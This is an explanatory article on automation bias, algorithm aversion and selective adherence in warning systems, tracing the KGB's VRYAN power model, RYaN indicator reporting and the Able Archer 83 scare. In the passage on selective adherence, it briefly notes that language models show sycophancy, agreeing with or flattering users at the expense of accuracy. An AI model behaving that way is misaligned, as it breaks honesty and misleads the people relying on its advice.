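# Automation bias and confirmed expectations in computer warning systems, from the Soviet VRYAN model to present decision aids

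## What warning systems do and how people come to rely on them

An early-warning system collects signs of a coming danger and alerts people while they can still act. Governments use these systems to watch for missile launches and preparations for war, and hospitals use them to identify patients who may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Many are also decision aids, which give people a recommendation, score or alert but leave the decision to them.

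A computer warning system can mislead its users in two ways. They may trust it too much, relying on its output instead of looking for evidence themselves, even when other evidence contradicts it. Psychologists call this tendency automation bias. The system may also present its users' own assumptions back to them as findings, because those assumptions shaped the data or the rules for combining them. Careful checking does not always expose this second problem, since the evidence available for a check often comes from the people who supplied the assumptions.

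### Tactical and strategic warning

Tactical warning comes when an attack is already under way and radar or other sensors detect forces moving toward their target. Strategic warning comes earlier, when analysts infer from an adversary's actions that it is probably preparing to attack. Cynthia Grabo, a US intelligence analyst from 1942 to 1980, makes roughly this distinction in *Anticipating Surprise* (2002), which she first wrote in the early 1970s as a classified textbook. She concedes that the distinction is not sharp, since many observers would call a judgement that an attack is imminent "tactical" even if no sensor has detected anything.

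Strategic warning depends on indicators. An indicator is an observable event, such as a call-up of reservists, that analysts take as a sign that someone is preparing an attack or other danger. Analysts list the indicators in advance and then watch for them. Grabo uses "indication" only for information that one of the listed steps is actually happening. The list is only a theory of how the adversary would behave, and if the theory is poor, people look for the wrong things.

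However many indications analysts collect, strategic warning remains a hypothesis that, in Grabo's words, "can be neither confirmed nor refuted until it is too late." Certainty does not always grow as an attack approaches. Grabo notes that the signs sometimes stopped appearing ten days or two weeks beforehand, so an analyst who followed only the latest reports could conclude that the danger was fading. The CIA's *Strategic Warning* describes an older American view that evidence of last-minute preparations would instead accumulate, and that intelligence would give its firmest warning in the final hours or days.

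People often confuse two Soviet warning systems associated with 1983. VRYAN was a KGB computer model that reportedly scored Soviet power against American power. Soviet officials called the overall military, economic and political balance between two sides the "correlation of forces." The model was used for strategic warning, alongside RYaN, the KGB-led programme for collecting indicators of a Western surprise nuclear attack. Some sources use the name VRYAN for the whole programme. The other system provided tactical warning, using satellites to detect missile launches, and it produced a false alarm in September 1983. The two systems took in different data, so a fault in one is not evidence of a fault in the other.

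### From observation to action

A warning goes through several steps before anyone acts on it, and each can go wrong in a different way. For example, a country's analysts might be watching a hostile neighbour.

Suppose a neighbouring country calls up reservists and somebody observes it. Observation can fail because a sensor malfunctions, or because the neighbour hides its preparations or stages misleading ones. Someone then has to turn the observation into an input, such as a cable, a form or a number in a database. This input may be false or slanted. An officer whose superiors have told him to look for war preparations may report the call-up and leave out that it happens every autumn.

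The next step is weighting, in which a formula or an analyst sets how much each input counts. A wrong premise at this step distorts the score even when the inputs are accurate. For example, if the designers assumed that the neighbour will attack as soon as it is the stronger side, every tank it builds will push the score toward war.

A warning system's output may be a number, an alert or a recommendation, and its form affects how people treat it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) draws on earlier reviews of experiments to report that people over-rely more on systems that recommend a specific action than on systems that only support their analysis. Over-reliance also grows when users get no case-by-case information about how confident they should be.

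The person who then reads the output may accept it without checking or notice only what he or she expected to see. Grabo lists many things that influence how people receive a warning, including their preconceptions about the adversary's likely course, their confidence in the briefer, and what they had for breakfast.

The final step is for someone to act on the warning, which does not always happen. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* cites an account by Douglas Borer, Stephen Twining and Randy Burkett in which US intelligence produced unambiguous warning of the Tet Offensive, the Korean War and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In their account, presidents and defence leaders largely failed to recognise it because they were pursuing other policies. It is easier to call a warning unambiguous afterwards, and Grabo remarks on how clear everything looks in retrospect. But she also recalls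 that analysts using indicators correctly forecast the North Korean attack of 1950 and that hardly anyone believed them.

A fault early in this chain is hard to detect at the end. A minister who receives a score of 70 out of 100 cannot tell from the number whether it reflects honest reports, slanted reports or a bad formula.

### Garbage in, garbage out

Programmers say "garbage in, garbage out" to mean that a computation on false or slanted inputs gives false or slanted results, however sound the computation. The idea is older than electronic computers. Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical calculating engines in the nineteenth century, recalled that people had twice asked him whether the right answers would come out if one put in the wrong figures.

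The earliest known printed use of "garbage in, garbage out" is in an article about the US Army's computer specialists in The Hammond Times, an Indiana newspaper, on 10 November 1957. Word Histories' *‘garbage in, garbage out’* (2022) reproduces the article. One of the specialists, William Mellin, explained that if the programmer makes mistakes, so will the machine, because it cannot think for itself. Mellin was talking about sloppy programming rather than bad data, so his version of the phrase also covers a wrong premise in the model. By 1961 newspapers were using the phrase more narrowly, to refer to data. In December of that year a Los Angeles Times reader complained that data processors had coined it to defend their position, when a proper system should have controls on input, processing and output.

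Nobody knows who coined "garbage in, garbage out." George Fuechsel, an IBM instructor, believed he had coined it in 1958 or 1959, but it was already in use by then. Atlas Obscura's *Is This the First Time Anyone Printed, 'Garbage In, Garbage Out'?* traces how he got the credit. An anonymous editor added the claim to Wikipedia in 2007, and someone soon marked it as needing a citation. Three years later a printed book repeated the claim, and in 2011 Wikipedia cited the book as its source. The dates suggest but do not prove that the book's author took the story from Wikipedia. If so, Wikipedia was in effect citing itself, which would be a small example of a feedback loop, a process in which a system's output changes the data it later receives.

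A later, sarcastic version of "garbage in, garbage out" is "Garbage In, Gospel Out", which the *GIGO* entry in the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, describes as a comment on people's excessive trust in computerised data.

### Automation bias and its two errors

Automation bias leads people to make omission errors, in which they miss a problem because the system did not flag it, and commission errors, in which they act on a wrong recommendation despite available evidence against it. Skitka defines the two in nearly the same way in *Automation*, a report to NASA on some of the early experiments.

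A pilot on autopilot makes an omission error if he fails to notice that the aircraft has drifted off its altitude because no alert sounded, even though the altimeter showed the drift. The British Post Office provides a notorious example of commission errors. Its faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, who ran local branches, for embezzlement. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) point out in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that there was substantial evidence that the system was wrong, but those relying on it preferred the unlikely explanation that hundreds of postmasters were thieves.

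An error counts as automation bias only if contrary evidence was available. Jovchevski and colleagues stress that a pilot who follows a bad instruction when nothing on the flight deck contradicts it has made a mistake but has not shown automation bias. They would also exclude at least some errors by operators with an unreasonable workload. Anyone judging a historical accident therefore has to ask what else the operator could have looked at, and whether there was time to look. Jovchevski and colleagues also distinguish a weak form of the bias, in which the user never consults the contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which the user knows of it and follows the machine anyway. They associate the weak form with negligence and the strong form with misplaced deference.

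Researchers disagree about why people rely on automated cues instead of checking for themselves. One explanation is that checking takes effort and the cue is a convenient substitute. Another is overtrust, a belief that the machine is more capable than it is. The evidence suggests that each explanation holds under different conditions. In early studies by Skitka and her collaborators, where contrary data were easy to reach, participants who believed computers were superior were much more likely to follow wrong advice. When participants had to work to obtain the data, such beliefs mattered less, and attention and effort mattered more.

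Relying on a machine is often sensible. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) cites an analysis of 136 studies of predictions about human health and behaviour, in which algorithms outperformed human forecasters by 10 percent on average. But good performance itself encourages over-reliance. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

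### Related tendencies

According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, most definitions of complacency require that a person monitoring an automated system checks it less often than they should and performs worse as a result. Complacency concerns how closely a person watches the system, while automation bias concerns the decision the person makes with its output. The two overlap in practice. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found that complacency appears when several tasks compete for an operator's attention, and concluded that automation bias depends on similar lapses of attention. They also found that experts were susceptible to both.

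Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, in which people reject automated advice that is better than their own judgement. Dietvorst and colleagues demonstrated it in five studies. In the first, 361 people acted as admissions officers and predicted how well business students had done. Some first saw how a statistical model performed on 15 applicants, some saw how they themselves performed, and others saw both or neither. All then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine a cash bonus. Across the studies, people who had seen the model perform, and therefore sometimes err, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the human forecaster. People forgave a human forecaster more readily than a model for the same mistake.

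*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes automation bias and algorithm aversion as opposites, with automation bias leading people to comply too much and algorithm aversion too little. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin add that strong automation bias rules out aversion, but a person without automation bias is not necessarily averse to algorithms and may trust the system about as much as it deserves.

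Confirmation bias is the habit of seeking, noticing and believing evidence that fits what one already thinks, and it can occur without a computer. For example, a doctor may give too much weight to findings that support the presumed diagnosis and ignore findings that refute it. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* discusses this alongside automation bias, in which the doctor accepts the system's guidance and stops looking for further evidence.

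Confirmation bias can lead people to follow a decision aid's advice when it matches their prior beliefs and discount it when it does not, a pattern called selective adherence. *Michael is better than Mehmet* examines this pattern in hiring. Selective adherence is easy to mistake for automation bias because both can lead users to follow bad advice. The two can be distinguished when the advice contradicts the user's beliefs, because someone with automation bias will still tend to follow it, while someone who adheres selectively will not. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can make such cases rare through sycophancy, their tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy.

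### How much to believe an alarm

How much a user should trust an alarm depends on three numbers. The hit rate is the share of real dangers that set off the alarm. The false-alarm rate is the share of safe occasions on which the alarm goes off. The base rate is how often the danger occurs, whether or not the alarm goes off.

Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, combines them. In words, the probability that the danger is real, given an alarm, equals the probability of a true alarm divided by the probability of any alarm, true or false. Writing *h* for the hit rate, *f* for the false-alarm rate and *b* for the base rate:

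P(danger | alarm) = (*h* × *b*) / (*h* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

Even an excellent warning system can produce mostly false alarms when the event it detects is rare. Suppose attacks come on one day in 10,000, and a system detects 99 percent of them but gives a false alarm on 1 percent of quiet days. Over a million days there will be 100 attacks, and the alarm will sound for 99 of them. It will also sound on 9,999 of the 999,900 quiet days. Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms, about 1 percent, will be real.

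Users notice this and adapt. *Deciding with the machine*, an article on nursing, describes a nurse who receives her third sepsis alert of the night for patients she considers stable. After weeks of false positives, she dismisses such alerts by reflex, which is called alert fatigue. The article also describes an omission error, in which a novice delays reporting a patient's subtle decline because the system has not flagged anything.

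There has never been a surprise nuclear attack between nuclear powers, so users have no base rate to work from and must supply their own estimate, which can largely determine the result. If an official thinks the chance of attack today is one in ten, the alarm in the example above raises it to about 92 percent. A colleague who starts from one in 10,000 ends up at 1 percent. Both calculations are correct, and the difference between them does not necessarily mean that either person is biased.

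An alarm is weaker evidence when the official's expectation has also shaped it. If collectors in the field, under orders to look for signs of war, report them as readily in quiet times as in dangerous ones, the hit rate equals the false-alarm rate, and an alarm should not change the official's estimate of the probability of war. An official who still believes that the hit rate is 99 percent and the false-alarm rate is 1 percent will raise that estimate from 10 percent to about 92 percent on no new information.

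## The KGB's VRYAN computer model and the reports that fed it

VRYAN took its name from the Russian initials for a sudden nuclear missile attack. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a top-secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The US government released the review in 2015 with many passages blacked out, including some that would identify its sources on the model. US intelligence received its most important information about VRYAN only in the spring of 1987, about eight years after the KGB began using it. People still dispute whether the model worked as the review's sources described, and whether it influenced anyone.

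### How the model scored Soviet power

The KGB developed VRYAN in the mid-1970s to track changes in the correlation of forces between the Soviet Union and the United States, and began running it in 1979. The KGB had reportedly told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making committee, that it could no longer assess this balance without such a model. The Politburo approved the idea.

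The board describes a project that was very large by the standards of Soviet computing. Military and economic specialists reportedly built a database of 40,000 weighted elements and a program that continually re-evaluated them. About 200 KGB employees entered new data. The State Planning Committee, which drew up the Soviet economic plans, supplied classified figures on the budget, the labour pool, natural resources and currency reserves. Staff could calculate the balance at any time, and the KGB reportedly sent results to the Politburo once a month.

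The model expressed Soviet power as a percentage of American power, which the designers fixed at 100. They believed the Soviet Union would be safe from an American first strike at 60, but preferred 70 for a margin of safety. They regarded 40 as critical. Below that level, the KGB and the military would tell the political leadership that they could not guarantee the country's security. Some KGB officers had at first hoped that technical progress would gradually raise the score, but by 1984 it had fallen to 45.

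Popular accounts sometimes give an earlier date for the score of 45. Blank's *Software Once Led Us to the Precipice of Nuclear War* puts it in 1983, the year of the most serious tension, but the board dates it to 1984. If the board is right, the score could not have alarmed anyone in 1983.

KGB analysts assumed that the United States might launch a surprise attack if it gained decisive overall superiority, so they treated a measure of relative strength as a warning of war. According to a 1988 US intelligence estimate quoted by the board, this assumption reflected a widespread Soviet belief that clear American superiority was inherently unstable. The board writes in one passage that the KGB wanted the model to show when Soviet weakness might tempt the Americans to strike, and in another that the KGB wanted it to show when that weakness might justify a Soviet first strike. A government that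 holds this assumption can easily move from the first question to the second.

The model provided no way to test its premise. The critical level was 40, so a score of 45 with no American attack would not count against the premise. If the score had fallen below 40 and the Soviet Union had then struck first, nobody would have learned whether the Americans had intended to attack. Some older evidence came from 1945 to 1949, when the United States had a nuclear monopoly and did not use it against the Soviet Union, although its arsenal was small for most of that time.

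It is also unclear where the designers got their thresholds. They had no past attacks from which to work out that 60 was safe and 40 was not. The board never saw the individual data elements, but its sources said the designers had drawn them from the military, political and economic factors that Soviet planners considered decisive in the Second World War. Those factors are a doubtful guide to whether one government will launch missiles at another, because they come from a war that lasted for years, in which a country could lose its western provinces and still outproduce the invader.

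Almost all Soviet leaders had trained as engineers, and the board suspected that this made them especially likely to trust a computer model that claimed to be scientific and reduced a confusing situation to numbers. The board offers no testimony from the leaders, so this is a guess about their psychology. Their training could also have made them more skeptical, since engineers learn early that a calculation is only as good as its assumptions.

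The board also cites American computer simulations that it says approximated VRYAN. These suggested that the Soviet Union needed to deliver 6,100 warheads to achieve its aims in a war, and that it could have delivered roughly a quarter of them after a surprise US attack. The simulations show that Soviet planners had grounds to worry about their vulnerability, but they do not confirm that 45 was the right score, because they count surviving warheads and the score is a ratio of national power.

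### What a weighted score can and cannot measure

An invented example with three components, instead of 40,000, shows how much such a score depends on its designers. Suppose the Soviet Union has 1.1 times the military strength of the United States, 0.5 times its economic output and 0.3 times its advanced technology. The designers weight each component by how important they think it is, with the weights adding up to 1. They multiply each ratio by its weight, add the results and multiply by 100, so a country equal to the United States on every component scores 100.

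A designer who thinks that armed forces matter most might choose weights of 0.5 for military strength, 0.3 for the economy and 0.2 for technology:

100 × (0.5 × 1.1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 76

A colleague who thinks that technology will decide the next war might choose 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5:

100 × (0.2 × 1.1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 52

On VRYAN's reported scale, a score of 76 is above the desirable level and a score of 52 is below the safe one. Both designers used the same facts about the two countries, but their choice of weights put their scores 24 points apart. That difference is nearly five times the gap between the reported Soviet score of 45 and the critical level of 40.

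A model with 40,000 elements would be less sensitive to any single weight, and random mistakes in the weights would tend to cancel out, but a belief shared by all the designers would push thousands of weights in the same direction. Some of the officials around the model did share such a belief. According to the board, a group of technocrats reportedly persuaded Yuri Andropov, who headed the KGB until 1982 and then led the country, that the Soviet Union would keep falling behind in economic power and scientific expertise. They may well have been right, but if designers with the same outlook gave the economy and science heavy weights, the falling score would have partly reflected what Andropov's advisers already thought.

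The score also doesn't measure the other side's intentions. Under the first set of weights, if the United States increased its military strength by a fifth, the military ratio would drop from 1.1 to about 0.92 and the score would fall from 76 to 67. It would fall by the same amount whether the Americans were preparing to attack or were afraid of being attacked. If the United States instead did nothing, and a bad year for Soviet industry and agriculture lowered the economic ratio from 0.5 to 0.4, the score would fall from 76 to 73. Someone who read the score as a measure of danger would have to conclude that the Soviet Union's bad economic year had made an American missile attack more likely.

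Canada would have scored far below 40 on such a scale of relative power, but its government did not expect an American attack. An analyst needs separate evidence about intentions to estimate the probability of war.

### The signs that RYaN officers looked for

The KGB looked for that evidence through RYaN. Andropov announced the programme in May 1981 at a conference of senior KGB officers, where he said that the new US administration was actively preparing for war. He ordered a special institute within the KGB to prepare instructions for stations abroad by November. Its staff asked for more time but were refused. According to the board, some officers in the field felt that the short deadlines had led to poorly conceived requirements.

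It is uncertain how much of this reporting went into the computer model. The board treats the model and the reporting programme as parts of one effort and uses the name VRYAN for both. It says that even innocuous items from newspapers and broadcasts ended up in the "data base", which may mean the model's database or the programme's files. Blank counts RYaN's indicators among the model's 40,000 factors, but the board does not. Some of the reports, such as those about parked cars, also seem hard to convert into a measure of national power.

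In February 1983 Moscow sent the head of the KGB's London station a telegram giving him a permanent assignment to uncover NATO preparations for a nuclear missile attack. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for British intelligence, smuggled the telegram out of the embassy and published it in a 1991 book with the historian Christopher Andrew. Schaefer, Jones and Fischer caution in *Forecasting Nuclear War* that the book reproduced only the first page of the Russian original and gave the rest in English translation. They add that documents from several Eastern Bloc archives help substantiate Gordievsky's account.

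The telegram set seven immediate tasks and thirteen longer-term ones. Some were obvious, such as watching nuclear depots and the people who would decide to use the weapons, but others were peculiar. CrimeReads' *Oleg Gordievsky the Greatest Spy You've Never Heard Of* reports that the telegram encouraged officers to count the lighted windows in government buildings at night and the cars in official car parks. Officers were also to watch slaughterhouses, because a sudden rise in the number of cattle killed might mean that the West was stockpiling food for a war. The telegram also told them to observe church leaders and senior bankers.

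KGB headquarters was especially interested in blood banks. It wanted its London officers to find the donor centres, record the price of blood and immediately report any sharp increase in the number of centres or the prices they paid. British donors were not paid, so price would not have shown whether the government was stockpiling blood before a war.

Moscow expected seven to ten days to pass between NATO's preliminary decision to attack and the attack itself. It told stations to report every two weeks, even if they had nothing new. A routine report could therefore arrive after the warning period had passed, and officers had to cable urgent signs separately. The board notes that the KGB had never before required its stations to report that they had found nothing. The rule was sensible in principle, because analysts who know how often a station looks and finds nothing can judge how unusual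 a positive report is. But the London station often failed to send its fortnightly reports, and Moscow had to keep reminding it.

By 1984 the KGB had expanded the list into a long catalogue, which it shared with the Stasi, the East German secret police. The KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984) covers politics, the armed forces, intelligence services, civil defence and the economy. Its political signs include many official cars at the White House, the arrival of former presidents in Washington, and officials suddenly leaving dinners at the same time. Its military signs include cancelled leave, the distribution of protective gear, and mass airlifts of troops from the United States to Europe.

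Schaefer and colleagues put the total at 292 indicators. They report that in 1986 the Stasi's foreign intelligence service said it was covering 226 of them, to varying degrees. It is unclear whether "covering" an indicator meant finding signs of it or only having someone in a position to look for them.

The full catalogue makes RYaN look more rational than the early excerpts did. For example, Schaefer and colleagues note that RYaN officers had identified and were watching the special aircraft from which a US president would command a nuclear war. But a sensible sign can still be weak evidence. Officials' cars would probably crowd the White House before an attack, but also during a crisis in the Middle East or a dispute over the budget. The catalogue lists more cars "than usual" near administrative buildings as a sign, which is useful only if someone has recorded how many are usual.

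The KGB depended on such outward signs because neither it nor the Stasi had agents who could report a decision to attack. Both services did have well-placed agents at NATO headquarters, who supplied detailed information about the crisis-management procedures NATO had designed to detect a Warsaw Pact attack in time to mount a defence. According to Schaefer and colleagues, this information should have reduced the services' suspicions at least a little, but it did not, because they decided that NATO could use the same procedures to prepare an attack of its own.

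Many of the indicators came from mirror-imaging, the assumption that an adversary will behave as one's own side would. The Warsaw Pact expected to stockpile oil and slaughter cattle in large numbers before a war, so its officers watched for NATO to do the same. East German officers looked for prominent Westerners moving suddenly into protected accommodation while their own government was building bunkers for its political, military and intelligence leaders. Schaefer and colleagues suggest that the KGB may have taken its template from the German invasion of 1941 because it had no more recent experience.

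This template suited an enemy who needed weeks to mobilise, but a third of US strategic nuclear forces were always on alert and the rest could be ready at short notice. An American government planning a surprise attack might also have avoided most of the visible preparations on the list to keep its plan secret. The indicators could therefore appear in peacetime and fail to appear before an attack.

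American analysts used similar lists. *Study in Indications Methodology* describes one with 123 types of action that a communist country might take if it intended to wage war. In *The Monitoring of War Indicators*, Patton recommends that American warning officers work from suspicious assumptions, including that the Soviet Union is looking for a good time to start a war. He wants them to consider every military exercise a possible rehearsal for an attack.

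Washington and Moscow thus started from similar premises. Patton recognised the danger of alarmist reporting but thought the American procedure limited it. Officers from several agencies reviewed the evidence together every week, and analysts could comment on the draft report before it went out. Patton was describing his own system and may have overrated it. Even so, the procedure gave sceptics a regular opportunity to object, which RYaN's reporting rules did not.

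### How officers came to report what they did not believe

The KGB's political officers in London who worked on RYaN did not believe an attack was imminent. Two of them told the head of the station that Moscow was wrong to think the United States was preparing for war. According to the board, they also suspected that the station was partly to blame because it had been sending alarmist reports to satisfy Moscow's demands.

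Gordievsky described "a vicious circle of intelligence collection and assessment." Moscow ordered its stations to report signs of war preparations, so officers who doubted that there were any still sent whatever they could find. Their superiors in Moscow took the reports as confirmation of the threat, became more worried and asked for more.

The board gives several examples from March 1984. The London station read in a British newspaper about a cruise missile exercise at Greenham Common, a US air base in England. It forwarded the story in a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance", a format it had not used for more than three years. Later that month, a junior officer heard a BBC report about cruise missiles and sent a second urgent message. The station also reported a local campaign for blood donors because it matched one of Moscow's requirements, and Moscow singled out this report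 for praise.

These reports were true, since there had been a missile exercise and a public appeal for blood donors, but they were misleading because of what the officers left out. By custom, KGB field reports did not name specific sources, and the London station sent ambiguous information without explaining it. A reader in Moscow could not tell that the information in the cable on Greenham Common was available to anyone who read a British newspaper. The station also did not balance such reports with the many signs it saw that normal life was continuing.

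Officers also had strong reasons to keep quiet about their doubts. According to CrimeReads, pointing out a superior's mistake in the KGB was more dangerous than revealing one's own ignorance, which is why nobody corrected Moscow's misunderstanding about the price of blood. The head of the London station considered the demands ridiculous but still made a token effort to meet them.

Moscow's instructions made missing an attack the one unforgivable mistake. In a 1981 speech that appears in History News Network's *The Soviet Side of the 1983 War Scare*, Andropov told the KGB that its main objective was "not to miss" the enemy's preparations for a nuclear strike. Viktor Chebrikov, a later KGB chairman, repeated the instruction in a secret letter of September 1984, which the National Security Archive's *The Soviet Side of the 1983 War Scare* (2018) describes. Officers who reported weak signs that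 came to nothing were following orders, but they would have had no excuse for holding back a sign that turned out to matter. It therefore made sense for each officer to send almost everything, although the combined reports were bound to mislead.

The London officers did not show automation bias, because they did not trust the system their reports fed. Their superiors in Moscow are harder to judge, because the stations left much of the contrary evidence out of their reports. The superiors could have asked for that evidence, but instead they sent London material that also suggested an attack. They once told the station that a NATO document calling for better communications in a crisis was another significant sign of preparations for a surprise attack.

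Much of this account probably comes from Gordievsky. The board had access to his debriefings, so its description of the London station is not fully independent of his. Some separate support comes from East Germany, where Markus Wolf, the head of foreign intelligence, and his officers considered the search for an imminent attack a burdensome waste of time but carried out their orders. Vadim Bakatin, the last KGB chairman, remembered RYaN differently. Schaefer and colleagues quote him describing it as a kind of window dressing, in which officers regularly reported that a given country was not planning to drop nuclear bombs in the next few days. If he was right about the whole period, Moscow also received many reassuring reports. But Bakatin took over only in 1991 and may have been thinking of RYaN's last years.

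### Why five signs may be worth no more than one

Accurate reports can also mislead when several of them have the same cause and an analyst counts each as separate evidence. Bayes' rule shows how large the error can be. It is easiest to use here in the form of odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is not. With *h* for the hit rate of a sign and *f* for its false-alarm rate:

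new odds = old odds × (*h* / *f*)

Suppose an analyst puts the odds of an attack at 1 to 10,000 and then receives reports of five signs. Each sign is three times as likely to appear before an attack as in ordinary times, so each on its own would triple the odds.

He can multiply by three for each sign if the signs are independent, meaning that once we know whether an attack is coming, seeing one sign does not make the others more likely. If a single military exercise produced all five, they count as one piece of evidence, and he should multiply by three only once.

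| Origin of the five signs | Multiplier | New odds of attack | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five independent causes | 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243 | 243 to 10,000 | about 2.4% |
| One exercise | 3 | 3 to 10,000 | about 0.03% |

The mistake gets worse as the list of indicators gets longer. Ten independent signs of the same strength would multiply the odds of an attack by 59,049 and raise its probability to about 86 percent. If all ten signs came from one exercise, the probability would be only 0.03 percent, but an analyst who treated them as independent would still put it at 86 percent.

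Large exercises produce many of the signs in the KGB catalogue at once: troops fly in from abroad, staffs move to reserve command posts, units practise with protective equipment, and radio traffic changes. Schaefer and colleagues point out that NATO's exercises in the autumn of 1983, including the nuclear command exercise Able Archer 83, would have matched several entries. The exercises involved an airlift of 16,000 US troops on radio-silent flights, a move to an alternate war headquarters in response to simulated chemical attacks, and a new format for messages releasing nuclear weapons.

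The catalogue also lists some signs twice. Restrictions on leave and the distribution of ammunition and food from mobilisation stocks appear among the signs of American readiness and again among the signs for NATO armies. Officials turning down invitations to receptions are one sign in Washington and another in the allied capitals. Cancelled leave at a US base in West Germany could easily have produced two entries from two stations, and an analyst in Moscow who tallied entries would have counted one event as two signs of war.

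The compilers had noticed part of this difficulty. Under one entry, officers were to report unusual activity in NATO military staffs only when it was unconnected with a large staff exercise. But another entry listed as a warning sign any units that NATO kept at increased readiness "under the pretext to conduct exercises", so exercises, the innocent explanation for the other signs, could also be treated as a sign.

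Soviet officers had some reason to suspect that an exercise could be cover for an attack. In their own war games, NATO always attacked out of a large training exercise, and the board notes that Soviet war plans had long provided for the Warsaw Pact to begin a pre-emptive attack in the same way. They could reasonably have asked what an attacking army would do that an exercising army would not, and given most weight to those actions. Patton similarly asked American analysts to identify the steps that a country would take only, or most probably, after it had decided on war. He also advised them to look for patterns of indicators instead of relying on single signs, which works only if the indicators in a pattern could have appeared separately.

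Schaefer and colleagues found no evidence in the surviving files that the KGB or the Stasi ranked their indicators of hostile intentions or gave them numerical weights. They also found no rule for how many indicators had to appear before analysts raised the alarm. VRYAN, by contrast, reportedly had 40,000 weighted elements for measuring power.

Some senior officers were uneasy about this. In August 1984 Lev Shapkin, a deputy director of KGB foreign intelligence, told Wolf that the indicators needed to be revised and made more precise, and raised the problem of being deceived by them. Wolf added a note asking for constant checks on whether particular developments really amounted to a crisis. The reporting nevertheless continued, and the Stasi's *About Results of Intelligence Activities to Note Indicators* (1988) is a translation of a Soviet report on signs of a surprise nuclear attack for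 January 1988, the month after the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty to eliminate their intermediate-range missiles.

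## Whether VRYAN influenced Soviet leaders in 1983

In November 1983 NATO rehearsed the start of a nuclear war in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Some historians believe that Soviet leaders thought the exercise was cover for a real attack, and popular accounts often add that output from the KGB's computers had predisposed them to think so. There is better evidence that the leaders feared an attack than that the computers contributed to their fear. The two claims are separate because the leaders could have feared an attack for other reasons, and even if the computer output had worried them for years, it may not have affected how they interpreted this exercise.

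### The exercise and the Soviet alert

Able Archer was an annual command-post exercise, in which headquarters staff practise giving and receiving orders and few troops move. From 7 to 11 November 1983, staffs from England to Turkey practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. In the script, as summarised by the historian Simon Miles in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), Soviet forces invaded Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway, then crossed into West Germany, using chemical weapons. NATO responded with nuclear strikes on Eastern European cities and, when these failed to stop the advance, with an all-out attack.

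Soviet intelligence watched the exercise every year, but the 1983 version had some new features. According to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, NATO forces in earlier scenarios had been at general alert throughout. In 1983, messages moved them, on paper, from normal readiness through each stage of alert. Some US aircraft also taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads.

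The Soviet response was unusual too. Air forces in East Germany and Poland went on alert, and helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would deliver them. The board reports that from 4 to 10 November air units cancelled all flights except intelligence missions, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. But US intelligence detected none of the large-scale preparations it expected before a war. The board concluded that the Soviets were genuinely worried, though it found the depth of their concern "difficult to gauge."

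Miles considers the alert routine signalling between rivals. He says it ended on 9 November, the day the exercise script moved to nuclear weapons, when a commander who feared a hidden attack would have been least likely to end it. This is a good argument if the date is right. But according to the board, flights were suspended until 10 November and the alert was withdrawn by 11 November, which would mean that Soviet forces stayed ready for most or all of the nuclear phase.

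### Testimony that both sides quote

The story that Moscow misread Able Archer began with Gordievsky. He said that on 8 or 9 November KGB stations received an urgent telegram that reported an alert at US bases and implied that the countdown to a nuclear first strike might have begun. Nobody has found the telegram in an archive. Miles traces most of the case for a near-war to four publications that all rest on Gordievsky's memory, and he argues that later writers made the evidence look broader by citing one another.

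Some Soviet evidence that does not depend on Gordievsky has since appeared. The National Security Archive (2018), a research group in Washington, published an article that the Soviet defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, wrote for the newspaper Pravda eight days after the exercise. He warned that NATO's exercises were becoming "increasingly difficult to distinguish from a real deployment of armed forces for aggression." The Pravda article could be propaganda. An article in a confidential journal of the Soviet General Staff repeated the warning in February 1984 and is harder to dismiss, although its author attributed part of the point to Western observers.

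Both sides of the dispute cite several of the same witnesses. Viktor Yesin, an officer at the headquarters of the Soviet missile forces, remembered going on combat alert and receiving news of the exercise every six or eight hours. He also said his colleagues knew NATO was only exercising, but could not fully rule out a strike. Miles quotes him as a sceptic, while the Archive quotes him as evidence of danger. His account suggests that officers thought an attack very unlikely but took precautions anyway.

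Andropov's views are just as hard to determine. In July 1981 he told Erich Mielke, the head of the Stasi, that the Americans were preparing for war but not willing to start one. Miles cites this as a sign that Andropov did not expect an attack, but leaves out the end of the remark, "Maybe I am wrong." Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, wrote that, with the probable exception of Andropov, the Soviet leaders he served did not believe an attack could come at any moment.

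Nate Jones, who edited a collection of documents on the exercise, writes that the Soviets "mistook a NATO war game for the prelude to an actual attack." In a National Security Archive commentary (2015), Jones and two colleagues call the board's report the strongest evidence yet that the danger was real, because the board had access to all the US intelligence files. Miles replies that such files show what Americans believed about Soviet leaders rather than the leaders' own beliefs. He points out that the Politburo held an emergency meeting after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner that September, but discussed only domestic matters at its first meeting after Able Archer. The Archive answers that Andropov was ill and made the important decisions from his hospital bed, but according to his security detail, no emergency visits took place.

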